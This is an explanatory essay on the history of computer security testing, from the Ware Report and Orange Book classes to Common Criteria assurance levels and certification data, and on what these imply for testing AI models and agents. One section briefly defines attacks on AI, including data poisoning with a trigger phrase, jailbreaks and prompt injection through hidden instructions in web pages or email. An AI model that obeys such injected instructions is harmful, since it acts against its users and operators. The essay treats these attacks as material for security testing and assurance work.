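# Cybersecurity testing standards and what they teach about testing the security of AI systems

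## What a security test can show

Cybersecurity testing is the examination of computer systems for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Since 1970, governments and industry have written criteria for secure products, set up laboratories to test against them, issued certificates, hired people to attack systems, and opened channels for outsiders to report flaws. The aim is *assurance*, which the textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020) defines as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. Buyers look to others for assurance because few of them can judge a security product themselves. Anderson writes that even the largest banks lack the staff to do so, and that bad products drive out good ones where customers cannot measure quality. AI developers and governments now apply many of these practices to AI models and the software around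 them, though some fit better than others.

Testing plays a different role in cybersecurity than in most regulated industries. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which summarises expert case studies from eight fields, groups civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals as fields with strict tests before a product goes into use. It puts cybersecurity in another group with the stress testing of banks. In this group, the tested system depends heavily on surroundings that keep changing, and regulators may use the tests more to learn about risk than to trigger enforcement. Part of the difference is surely that attackers, unlike physical hazards such as metal fatigue, adapt to whatever the tests cover.

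### Why a failed attack proves so little

A thief who guesses a six-letter bank password shows that it was too weak. But if nobody has guessed it after a year, it may be strong enough, or nobody may have tried very hard yet. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, reports that he has used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't show that the password is secure. It also doesn't refute the claim that a thief will guess it eventually, because that claim has no deadline.

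The same holds for a team of hired attackers. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that these testers did not find a weakness with this much effort.

Herley defines Y as the set of all things that will avoid bad outcomes from now on. A break-in shows that an item is outside Y, but no observation can show that an item is inside it, because membership depends on the whole future. This means nobody can refute the claim "every secure system has feature X", since that would require showing that a system without X is secure. New attacks can therefore justify adding a requirement to a standard, but no observation can justify removing one, so the list of requirements tends to grow. This argument applies only to claims with no time limit. A year's records could refute the claim "thieves will break into at least one in twenty of these accounts within a year",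 so a tester who wants to make a checkable claim has to state a period and a population.

Failed attempts to find a flaw give some information about a system's security, and in simple cases one can calculate how much. If a system has a single flaw and testers try inputs at random, the probability that the flaw is still undiscovered after t tests is about e^(−Et), where E reflects the share of possible inputs that trigger it. If one input in a thousand triggers the flaw, the chance of missing it is 37% after 1,000 tests and less than 1% after 5,000. Large systems improve much more slowly with testing. Anderson cites long records, beginning with IBM's mainframe operating systems, in which the chance that the system will fail the next test falls only as k/t, for some constant k. The mean time between failures then grows in proportion to the testing time, so supporting a claim of a million hours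 between failures takes roughly a million hours of testing. The result holds for the conditions of the test and gives almost no information about how the same program will perform elsewhere.

An attacker makes the defender's position even worse, because the defender has to find the same flaws the attacker finds. In Anderson's worked example, a product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker with a small team tests for 10,000 hours a year and finds about ten bugs. A government defender with vastly more people tests for 100 million hours and finds about 100,000, a tenth of the total. The defender therefore has about a 10% chance of having found any given one of the attacker's ten bugs, and about a one in ten billion chance of having found all ten.

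The numbers are exaggerated, as Anderson says, because real bugs are not independent. If most of them are of one kind, such as writing past the end of the memory set aside for a program, a single change to the programmers' tools can block most of them. That change took years, and some of these bugs still get through. But bugs would have to be very strongly correlated to make up for a one in ten billion chance, and most defenders can't hope to put in ten thousand times the effort.

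### Four questions inside "is it secure?"

People who ask whether a product is secure usually want to know whether it meets its specification, whether the specification is right, whether a capable attacker can break it, and whether it will stay secure after changes. A door lock can meet its specification and still fail on the other three. In 2000, Anderson writes, a testing laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes but had no requirement about bumping, a technique in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key so that the pins jump. By 2010 bumping tools were good enough to be a major threat. Such a lock still met its specification, but the specification omitted an important attack, a burglar with the right tool could get in, and the certificate had become misleading even though the lock had not changed.

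Most of the procedures around standards exist to check whether a product meets its specification. A *standard* is a document, approved by a recognised body, that sets rules or characteristics for repeated use. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a standard that states the pressure a water pipe must withstand and the method for checking it. A laboratory applies the method to a sample, and the pipe passes or fails. This is a *conformance test*. Carnahan and Phelps prefer standards like this one, which set the required performance and let the maker choose the material, to standards that prescribe a copper pipe of a given gauge. In security, the equivalent choice is between requiring a result, such as that no outsider can read a device's secret keys, and requiring a particular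 encryption algorithm.

A test produces only data, which someone must then use to vouch for the product. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, sorts assessors into first parties (the supplier), second parties (those with a user's interest in the product, such as purchasers) and third parties (those who are independent of the supplier and have no such interest). A supplier's statement about its own product is a *declaration*, and a third party's is a *certification*. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) defines *accreditation* as a third party's formal statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent to carry out specific tasks. None of these statements guarantees that a product will withstand attack, because a competent, accredited laboratory can test it honestly against a poor standard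 and the certificate will still be accurate.

Testers therefore need to ask separately whether the specification is right. In the simplest failures, it covers too little. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the electrical cord but not the heating element. A harder case is seL4, an operating-system kernel. Researchers proved mathematically that information in seL4 flows through storage only as its security policy permits. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, Spectre was discovered five years later and violated the property they had proved. Spectre is a leak in the processor itself, and a proof about software takes the hardware as given. Herley makes the general point that one can observe whether a system meets a list of security goals, but the claim that meeting them is enough to keep attackers out stands only until someone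 attacks in a way the list doesn't cover.

To learn whether a capable attacker can break a product, an organisation has to let people try. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system's design, code or configuration that an attacker can exploit, and a *penetration test* is an authorised attempt, within an agreed scope, to find and exploit vulnerabilities. NIST's glossary gives several definitions of *penetration testing*. In one, testers use the tools and techniques of actual attackers, often on real systems and data, and look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. Others add that testers typically work "under specific constraints", which real attackers do not. The great advantage of a penetration test over a conformance test is that testers can attack things no specification mentions, but the result depends on who the testers were. Anderson offers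 as a rough measure of assurance whether capable, motivated people have attacked the system enough, then asks how one would define "enough" and "the system". Readers can't answer either question if the test report omits the testers' time, skill, access and scope.

Lastly, products change after they are tested. Anderson writes that ten years earlier, engineers knew how to secure a system either by patching it every month, as with phones and laptops, or by testing it exhaustively before sale and keeping it offline, as with cars and medical devices. Cars and medical devices have since gone online and need patches too. A patch removes known flaws but also makes the product slightly different from the one the laboratory tested. Certifiers can address this through *surveillance*, the standards term for repeating some of the checks so that the original statement remains valid. Older schemes were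 not designed to determine how often to repeat those checks for a product that changes monthly.

### Models, applications and agents

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters, which its developers adjust by training it on large amounts of data. By itself, a language model only takes in text and produces text. An *application* puts ordinary software around a model. A customer-service chatbot, for example, adds the operator's instructions, user accounts, a store of documents and perhaps a filter on the answers. An *agent* is an application in which the model also chooses actions and uses tools, so it can run code, read email or make purchases. An error that would only produce a wrong sentence from the model alone can lead an agent to delete a file or make a payment.

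Testers therefore have to say which of these they tested. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is an AI component. They add that individually safe components can combine into a vulnerable system, and that a secure system can contain an insecure component if the right controls surround it. If so, a model's test result, good or bad, does not carry over to the agent built on it. In practice, teams tend to test only part of the system. In the literature they discuss, no paper on conventional security teams recorded an attack on an AI component. The papers on AI teams all did, but they left out stages such as scanning the surrounding system for vulnerabilities.

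Five kinds of attack on AI come up repeatedly:

- *Adversarial examples*: the attacker alters an input slightly, on purpose, so that the model misjudges it. A few changes to a photograph, too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier give it the wrong label.
- *Data poisoning*: the attacker plants material in the data from which a model learns, so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears.
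- *Model extraction*: the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a working copy of it or to recover some of its parameters.
- *Jailbreaks*: a user finds an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.
- *Prompt injection*: the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI system that reads the material follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Here the user is normally the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

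Three properties of AI models make them awkward to test by the older methods.

AI models learn their behaviour in training. Developers choose the data and the training method, but nobody writes down what the model should do for each input, so a conformance test has much less to check against. Someone can still write a requirement such as "the model must refuse to help with weapons", but then has to decide case by case what counts as help. Sinha and colleagues add that models succeed and fail in ways people do not predict, and that the cause of a failure is often hard to work out afterwards.

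Passing a test once is weaker evidence of security for a language model than for a system that behaves the same way every time. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a request that the model refuses once may succeed on another try. If an attack works on 1% of independent attempts, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing it fail every time, but an attacker who tries it 500 times will almost certainly succeed.

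A flaw in an AI model often can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. Common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as failing to check what a user has typed in, and a small change to the code will often remove them. But many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade, and Sinha and colleagues judge that they have made little progress. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that conventional systems also have flaws with no general remedy, such as Spectre and the insecurity of the protocol that routes traffic across the internet, but these look like exceptions, whereas such flaws seem much closer to the norm in AI models. Engineers handle the conventional cases by patching particular exploits and adding layers of defence that make attacks harder.

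### A short chronology

In 1970 a task force led by the computer scientist Willis Ware gave the US Department of Defense a report on the security of shared computers, now known as the Ware Report. From 1985 to 2000, by Anderson's dates, the National Security Agency evaluated products against the department's criteria, the Orange Book. Meanwhile, European governments developed a shared scheme called ITSEC. NIST launched FIPS 140, its programme for testing cryptographic hardware, in 1994. In 1994 and 1995 the United States and its allies did most of the work on the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced their national ones. The European Union's Cybersecurity Act, passed in 2019, provides for EU-wide certification of products, services and processes. In March 2025 NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI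 systems and defences against them. In April the European standards organisation ETSI published a technical specification with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

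## The Orange Book and its security classes

The Orange Book, which set the precedent for governments grading commercial computer products for security, grew out of a military problem. In the early 1960s the US armed forces could protect classified data by running jobs on a computer in a locked vault. By the end of the decade they were moving to machines that many people with different clearances used at once from terminals. Lipner, a participant in this history, gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). Most of its cargo and passenger flights were unclassified, but it occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted to handle both kinds on one mainframe, with uncleared staff logged in.

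In the Ware Report, formally *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), a Defense Science Board task force concluded that the technology of the time could provide acceptable security in a closed environment, where every user had a clearance and worked at a protected terminal on protected lines. It could not do so in an open environment with uncleared users and unprotected lines, which was roughly what the airlift command wanted. The task force also asked the Department of Defense to appoint a technical body to certify systems, but warned that this would be hard to do quickly because certification was a new field. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces the Orange Book's procedures to these proposals, which included periodic recertification.

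### The reference monitor

The Air Force still wanted shared machines, partly because it would otherwise have to buy separate computers or clear every user for the most secret data on the system. It commissioned a second study, which James Anderson, a consultant (not the textbook author cited earlier), wrote up for a panel of experts as *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The panel thought that solving the problem might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent.

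The panel worried most about a malicious user who already had an account and could run their own programs to attack the operating system, which is supposed to keep users apart. Designers of commercial systems had built controls against accidents but dismissed deliberate attacks as unrealistic. James Anderson reports that none of the known "tiger teams", the penetration testers of the day, had failed to break in. The panel doubted that repairs would help, since nobody could tell whether a team had found every flaw, and recommended designing security in from the start.

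Its proposal was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to read or change data against a security policy. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by one of the Orange Book's authors, quotes the three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with the monitor, because an attacker who can alter it can switch it off.
- Programs always go through it, because a single path around it makes the checks useless.
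- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third condition makes it possible to check the other two. Nobody could test a whole operating system exhaustively, but if all the security depended on one small part, an evaluator could concentrate on that part. Schaefer recalls researchers claiming that the system would then be secure even if an adversary wrote everything else. Builders found it hard to confine security to a small part, because other programs have to be trusted too. Programs that schedule jobs or allocate memory, for example, can leak information between users even when they work as specified. People in the field began to use the term *trusted computing base* for all the parts on which security depends. Schaefer thinks that this vaguer term led people to give up on simplicity.

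A monitor also needs a policy to enforce. Under *discretionary* access control, users decide who may see their files. This doesn't stop a hostile program that a user runs unknowingly, since the program has the user's permissions and can copy a private file where others can read it. Under *mandatory* access control, every file has a classification label and every user has a clearance. Whatever a file's owner would allow, users can't read files above their clearance, and a program that handles secret data can't write it to a file with a lower label. The hostile program therefore can't copy a secret file to where users without the clearance can read it.

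At first the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency paid contractors to build such systems. The most ambitious project, a redesign of the Multics operating system around a small security core, lost its funding in 1976. Officials then decided to publish criteria instead, so that commercial vendors would build secure products and the government would evaluate them. The Department of Defense set up a Computer Security Center at the National Security Agency in 1981, and the Center published the criteria, in an orange cover, in August 1983.

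### One ladder for every buyer

The Orange Book's drafters disagreed about how to structure the criteria. Some wanted vendors to choose from separate lists of features and assurance requirements, since a system that only processes fixed transactions needs different protection from one where users write programs. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, argued for a short ladder of classes. According to Schaefer, he reasoned that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but can't compare competing technical designs. Schell won, and each class combined a fixed set of features with a fixed depth of examination.

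The table below shows what each class added to the one beneath it. Some descriptions come from Schaefer's account of the May 1982 draft. According to Lipner, the classes in that draft were almost the same as the final ones.

| Class | Name | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Minimal Protection | Nothing; the class for products that failed to reach a higher one |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | User login, and discretionary control over who may use which files |
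| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | Individual accountability, a log of security events, and no leftover data from deleted files in new ones |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | Classification labels and mandatory access control |
| B2 | Structured Protection | Wider mandatory control, a model of the security policy, and a search for covert channels |
| B3 | Security Domains | Evidence that the trusted part meets the reference monitor's conditions |
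| A1 | Verified Design | A formal specification of the design and a proof that it satisfies the policy model, with no new features |

A *covert channel* passes information through something not meant to carry it. For example, a program with access to secrets could fill and empty the disk in a pattern, which a program without access reads by watching the free space.

The classes look more orderly than the process that produced them. B3 was the lowest class that required vendors to let users list people who may *not* open a file. Schaefer explains that the requirement went there because no other class was left. C2 had just gained the audit log, B1 was supposed to add only labels, B2 was already very hard, and A1 was reserved for formal proofs. The drafters also hadn't settled what should happen when a person is on the permitted list but belongs to a group on the forbidden one, and Schaefer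 doesn't think anyone ever resolved this satisfactorily.

The Center saw C2 as a starting point for existing products. Its staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". They thought the interesting work was at B2 and above, and expected vendors to move on to those classes quickly.

### How an evaluation ran

The Center accepted only US products. A vendor began by sending it a proposal with its goals and technical approach, which the Center used to estimate the staff it would need. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes the stages that followed. While the vendor was still developing the product, evaluators monitored the work and commented on it, but they avoided giving advice, partly for legal reasons. This stage usually ended six to eight months before release. Evaluators then analysed the design and implementation in depth and wrote an initial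 report at about the time the vendor gave the product to its first trial users. Finally, they tested the finished product, which included trying to break into it. If it passed, the Center added it to the Evaluated Products List. A maintenance programme later allowed vendors to update products rated C2 or B1 without repeating the whole process.

The evaluators worked for the government or for federally funded research centres, and vendors paid nothing for an evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues point out that in later schemes the vendor chooses and pays a laboratory.

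Much of the trouble came from the wording. The C2 requirements, for example, called for access control over "named objects", such as files and programs. Evaluators and vendors disagreed about whether this included the channels that running programs use to send each other messages. They also disagreed about how far login and auditing should apply to operators in the machine room, who could pick up the printouts anyway. At first the evaluators asked the people who had written the criteria what they had meant. These writers often disagreed with each other, although none of them had noticed any ambiguity while writing.

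The Center therefore began to issue formal *interpretations*, which it treated like case law. Each was proposed, discussed and revised in a process that Schaefer says took "weeks to months to years". Meanwhile, evaluators couldn't give the vendor a final answer, even when the product's design depended on it. Schaefer adds that interpretations always seemed to create new requirements instead of just clarifying old ones, which people called "criteria creep". In 1988, someone on the online forum for evaluators and vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

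The Orange Book required very little design documentation at C2 and B1, but evaluators insisted on much more because they could not otherwise understand the products well enough to judge them. The result was still wasteful. Lipner writes that vendors hired people to produce documents that satisfied the evaluators but that the vendors' own developers did not use. He also describes a vendor whose system controlled access in an unusual way. The evaluators made the vendor build an extra tool that reported users' permissions in a form the evaluators could understand.

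By the end of a long evaluation, the rated version of a product was several maintenance releases behind the one on sale. Some vendors cancelled projects because the hardware had become obsolete before the evaluators finished.

### The results

One of the first products to complete an evaluation embarrassed the Center. The May 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to data on IBM mainframes, as a candidate for C2. In 1984 RACF became the only product ever to receive the lower C1 rating. Lipner recalls that the problem was leftover data from deleted files, which IBM's engineers thought would take too much computing time to clear. Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, says the problem was the audit log, because IBM's customers wanted the option to switch it off for speed. They may both be partly right, and in both versions IBM preferred performance to a higher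 rating. A competing product, ACF2, cleared leftover data and received C2 at about the same time.

By 1990 vendors had completed 12 evaluations at C2, and three products had reached B1. Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems at B2 or above. The Center shifted its attention to the lower classes under the slogan "C2 by '92", based on a 1987 policy that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner's yearly figures show that evaluations then rose, from 20 between 1984 and 1990 to 56 from 1991 to 1998, with a peak of 17 in 1994. Only 15 of the 76 were at B2 or above, and these counts include repeat evaluations of new versions.

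The slow process explains part of this record, but the security policy was probably a bigger problem. Mandatory access control protects secrets from people without clearance, and most companies don't classify their data that way. They often care more about *integrity*, which means preventing improper changes to data such as the accounts. The National Research Council committee pointed out that a system designed for commercial integrity rules might not qualify for a rating, and that vendors got no credit for adding such features to a qualifying system. Vendors also got no credit for going beyond A1. When the committee wrote, no rated computer had been evaluated with network software, so connecting one to a network formally voided its evaluation.

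Customers also found mandatory controls unpleasant to use. This was foreseeable, because the military had tried something similar in the late 1960s on a system called ADEPT-50. It gave each new file the highest classification of any file the user had opened during the session, and only people with access to all of those files could open the new one. Users regularly created files that nobody could open once they were closed. The Naval Research Laboratory later tested the formal policy model on military email and found it almost unusable. Designers could make such systems workable by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules, but this undermined the mathematical argument for the model. By 1990, Lipner writes, it was clear that commercial customers did not require mandatory controls and would not use them.

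Even government buyers made poor use of the Orange Book's ratings. Schaefer recalls a procurement officer who would not let the Air Force ask for a B2 system, because Multics was the only one and the requirement would be anticompetitive. Other buyers demanded A1 when B1 would have been enough, and at least one demanded A2, a class that had been dropped because nobody could meet it. Schaefer and his colleagues could not persuade the Center's director to use a commercial product from the Center's own list.

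Schaefer says that slow, overcautious evaluation ended vendors' participation, while Lipner attributes the shortage of highly rated products mainly to weak demand. The figures seem to support Lipner's view, at least for the lower classes. Vendors completed many more evaluations in the 1990s, after the government had told agencies to buy C2, even though evaluations remained burdensome. At the higher classes, Digital Equipment cancelled its evaluation in 1990 for lack of a market, and IBM gave its B2 version of the Xenix operating system to a consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. The two causes are hard to separate completely, though, because a product that reaches the market years late will find fewer buyers.

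The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book, but for some years evaluations worked in much the same way. In early 2014 the US branch of the new scheme, the successor to the Center, stated that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost. From then on, it would test only specific features against tight specifications.

### What the Orange Book achieved

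The best argument for the Orange Book is that the features C2 required became normal. Most major vendors had their operating systems evaluated at that class, and access control, individual logins and audit logs are common today. Lipner grants this but leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway. I think some vendors clearly would have, because any company with many users on one machine has reasons to keep those users apart, though the criteria may have made it happen sooner. Having the features also didn't prove that a system could resist attack. A panelist quoted in the National Research Council's *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) said of C2 ratings that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't".

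Using only a few fixed classes also has advantages. It concentrates demand, so vendors can spread the cost of development over more customers, and evaluators get faster at judging products when they see many of the same class. Schaefer still defends the fixed classes. He thinks the Common Criteria, which let people write their own sets of requirements, left buyers with too many slightly different sets to compare. The National Research Council committee instead recommended "somewhat less bundled" criteria, partly because simple ratings mislead inexperienced buyers into thinking they can solve a complex problem by choosing the right grade.

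Lipner's overall verdict is negative. He credits the Orange Book with making vendors aware of security and moving governments toward international cooperation, but thinks it diverted a lot of research and engineering into features that customers never used. He was on the 1972 panel and reviewed the criteria before publication, so he is unlikely to be biased against them.

### Grading AI models before defining a secure one

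The Orange Book had one large advantage over any attempt to write graded security classes for AI now, because its policy was decades old and precise. Every document had a label and every person a clearance, so one could state mathematically what the computer must never allow. Even so, most buyers didn't want that policy, and the book's own writers couldn't agree on what its sentences meant.

No comparable policy exists for an AI model, since nobody writes down what it should do for each input. If a standards body set ranked security classes today, it could define them by particular defences, such as a filter on the model's answers, but it would risk entrenching those defences and giving no credit for better ones. Or it could use broad terms like "harmful output" and leave evaluators to work out the meaning case by case, which would probably lead to the same slow accumulation of interpretations.

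Some requirements can still be useful. C2 worked as well as it did because engineers already knew how to build logins and audit logs and could check that they were there. The ordinary software around an AI model is similar. A standard could reasonably require an agent's operator to log every action the agent takes and limit which files it can open, even if no one has settled what a secure model is.

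For the model itself, it would make sense to try draft criteria on real systems first and to publish the worked examples with the text. The Orange Book's 1982 draft included such examples, but they were removed. Evaluations also revealed flaws in the criteria, but after August 1983 the Center's management refused to reopen the wording because it needed the rest of the Department of Defense to agree to the text as a formal standard. Schaefer describes having to defend criteria that he and his colleagues knew were flawed.

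## The Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying products

Unlike the Orange Book's classes, the Common Criteria separate what a product should do from how thoroughly it is examined. A vendor or a group of buyers writes the security requirements and chooses a depth of examination, and a laboratory checks the product to that depth. According to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022), six governments (the US, Canada, Germany, France, the UK and the Netherlands) created the scheme by merging the Orange Book with its Canadian and European counterparts. The scheme is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408.

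The requirements can be almost anything, so the scheme has covered a wide range of products. *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson's textbook chapter, mentions profiles for smartcards, voting machines and transponders that record when someone last emptied a household bin. But a buyer learns very little from a certificate without reading the requirements behind it.

### One product, from claim to certificate

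Suppose a vendor sells a device that sends confidential files from an office to a server. The vendor first decides exactly which product, version and configuration the laboratory will examine. This is called the *target of evaluation*, and it can be only part of what the customer buys.

The vendor then writes a *security target*, a document that sets out the security claims for this particular product. It begins with the problem the device is supposed to solve. Sun and colleagues give sample statements of three kinds, several of which fit this device:

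- *Threats* are things an attacker might do. Here, an attacker may try to intercept communications from the device.
- *Organisational policies* are rules the customer imposes, such as archiving the audit logs every seven days.
- *Assumptions* are statements about the surroundings that the evaluators take as true. Here, the device stands in a secure area and trained people operate it.

Another sample assumption is that nobody will connect the product to an insecure network. If this vendor adopted that assumption, it would largely remove the threat of interception, which is the main reason to buy the device.

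The *objectives* come next, and they divide the work between the product and its surroundings. The device has to keep files confidential on their way to the server, while the customer has to train its staff. Anderson describes the tables that justify this division by showing which objectives deal with each threat, and which threats or assumptions make each objective necessary.

The vendor translates the device's objectives into *functional requirements*, which state what the product must do. These come from a catalogue with eleven classes, including audit, cryptographic support and user identification. The *assurance requirements* state what the vendor and the evaluators must do to show that the functions work, such as supplying design documents, running tests and searching for vulnerabilities.

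A vendor can base its security target on a *protection profile* and claim conformance to it. A profile is a reusable statement of threats, assumptions and requirements for one class of product, such as databases or smartcards. It avoids describing any particular design so that buyers can compare products that meet it. Anyone can propose a profile and have a laboratory evaluate it. Sun and colleagues took part in an Australian project that wrote a profile for appliances that manage encryption keys.

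The laboratory examines the vendor's evidence, tests the product and writes a technical report. A certification body reviews the report and, if satisfied, issues the certificate and a public summary. Most evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros, according to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), and the process can take months or years. The vendor pays, and a later section discusses the incentives this creates.

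Countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement agree, within limits, to accept each other's certificates, so vendors don't have to repeat the evaluation in every market. Sun and colleagues counted 31 members in March 2021, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 only accepted them. China and Russia use versions of the criteria but are outside the arrangement.

### What the evaluation assurance levels measure

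The depth of examination has its own scale, the *evaluation assurance level* (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. The table gives the standard's name for each level and the main thing that level adds.

| Level | Name in the standard | Main addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Evaluators test the security functions against their description |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The vendor supplies basic design information and its own test results |
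| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller tests, and checks on how the vendor controls development |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A more detailed design, and access to the source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted, precisely defined notation |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A more structured design, and a more demanding search for vulnerabilities |
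| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical proof about the design |

EAL4 is the highest level that commercial products commonly reach. In 2020, Anderson counted 85 of 1,472 products at EAL6 or above. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the vendor added one or more requirements from a higher level.

None of these levels determines what the product must protect or against whom. One certified firewall may have a security target that lists ten threats, while another's lists only three. If the second firewall has the higher EAL, its buyer has stronger evidence, but about fewer threats. Sun and colleagues say that a higher level indicates a more secure product only when the two security targets contain the same, necessary security features.

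The assumptions behind an evaluation matter just as much. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of a version of Windows certified at EAL4. The evaluation had assumed a well-managed community of users with no hostile intent. Many offices connected to the internet don't meet that description, so the certificate is weak evidence of how Windows would fare in them.

### Do deeper evaluations go with fewer flaws?

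The best data on this question come from the same 2023 study. Its software downloaded the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, nearly the whole history of the scheme, and matched the products to the US National Vulnerability Database. This database lists the products and versions affected by each CVE (a publicly catalogued vulnerability). The software matched products only when the vendor and version agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

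The software found at least one known vulnerability for 88 active and 274 archived certificates, about 7% of the total. This is a lower bound, because the software could link only 684 certificates to any product record in the database. The 362 affected certificates are more than half of those 684. The true share probably lies between 7% and that higher figure, since a product with no reported flaws is less likely to have a record.

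About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product received its certificate, so the evaluators had no public reports to work from. The most common types, such as writing past the end of a piece of memory, were also common in open-source software. Certification doesn't seem to have eliminated any of the usual kinds of mistake.

Janovsky and colleagues then asked whether products that were evaluated more deeply had fewer or milder vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if products that rank higher on one scale always rank lower on the other, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They measured severity by CVSS, a standard score from 0 to 10.

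| Depth of examination | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Configuration management | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Flaw remediation | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Products with a higher EAL had about as many known vulnerabilities as those with a lower one, but the vulnerabilities tended to be less severe. The correlations with severity are moderate, and the study can't show that the evaluation reduced it. Vendors willing to pay for EAL5 may write better software anyway, and products simple enough for a deep examination may have fewer places where a severe flaw could go unnoticed.

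The last row, flaw remediation, has the opposite sign. It covers the vendor's procedures for receiving reports of flaws and fixing them. The study tested only for negative correlations, so it did not test whether this one is significant. One possible explanation is that vendors with good procedures publish more of their flaws, so a count of CVEs partly measures how open vendors are about them. If vendors at higher EALs also report more, this would weaken the near-zero result for EAL.

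The researchers also read 25 official updates to certified products that had developed known vulnerabilities. In several updates, the vulnerabilities were dismissed as outside the target of evaluation and the reasons were given only in a confidential report, so outsiders can't tell whether those reasons were good.

### Anderson's criticisms and the case of smartcards

Anderson's objections to the scheme are mostly about how vendors use the freedom it gives them. The most common complaint is the cost. A start-up that wants to sell a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that guards encryption keys, may have to spend several million euros and several years on certification. Established firms can do this more easily, and Anderson argues that the scheme protects them from competitors.

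He also objects that the scheme excludes the strength of cryptographic algorithms and the administrative procedures around a product, which in practice means that evaluators ignore usability. A device can pass even if ordinary staff will regularly configure it wrongly.

Vendors can exclude more by writing the profiles themselves. Anderson says they write profiles around the things they can do easily, for instance by having the code that starts a device evaluated while leaving out most of its operating system. His clearest example is the smartcard that signs documents electronically. The card can protect its secret key, but it has no trustworthy screen to show the user what it is signing. Malicious software on the user's computer can therefore show the user one document and send the card another. The profiles excluded this problem because it was too hard to solve, and a certified card will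 put a valid signature on whatever the malicious software sends.

Despite these serious objections, the scheme has worked better for smartcards than for most products. Anderson himself credits it with limited success in smartcards and related devices. Banking rules and electronic-signature laws created steady demand, and for a while SOG-IS, a committee of European intelligence agencies, kept evaluators honest. Janovsky and colleagues report in *Chain of trust* that smartcards account for 32% of all certificates, and that 97% of those smartcard certificates are at EAL4 or higher.

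Smartcards also suit the method because they do a few fixed things and consist of layers, with a chip at the bottom, an operating system above it and an application on top. A laboratory can evaluate the chip once, and the makers of many cards can reuse the result. By November 2023, about 62% of certified smartcards relied on another certified product in this way.

It's much harder to show that smartcards have fewer flaws. The 2023 study found only two distinct vulnerabilities in them, affecting 23 certificates, but this is weak evidence of security because the industry mostly doesn't report flaws through the CVE catalogue. The researchers excluded smartcards from their correlations for the same reason. Smartcard evaluations have a better reputation mainly because of expert judgement and the demands evaluators make.

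Reuse also spreads any flaw that evaluators miss. *Chain of trust* traced references between 5,394 certified products and found that about a dozen chips supported more than 10% of them. An Infineon chip had the most dependents, 77 other certified products. It contained a library with the ROCA vulnerability, a weakness in key generation that let attackers work out a private key from the public one.

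Estonia's national identity cards used the same library on a different certified chip. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation sent EU governments a memo about the flaw, which named two affected card products but not the chip's maker. Estonia's government didn't learn that its cards were vulnerable until September, shortly before an election in which people could use the cards to vote online. When Janovsky and colleagues later ran their software on the case, it linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those. The certificates had contained much of the information needed to trace the flaw, but it was spread across thousands of documents that nobody had connected.

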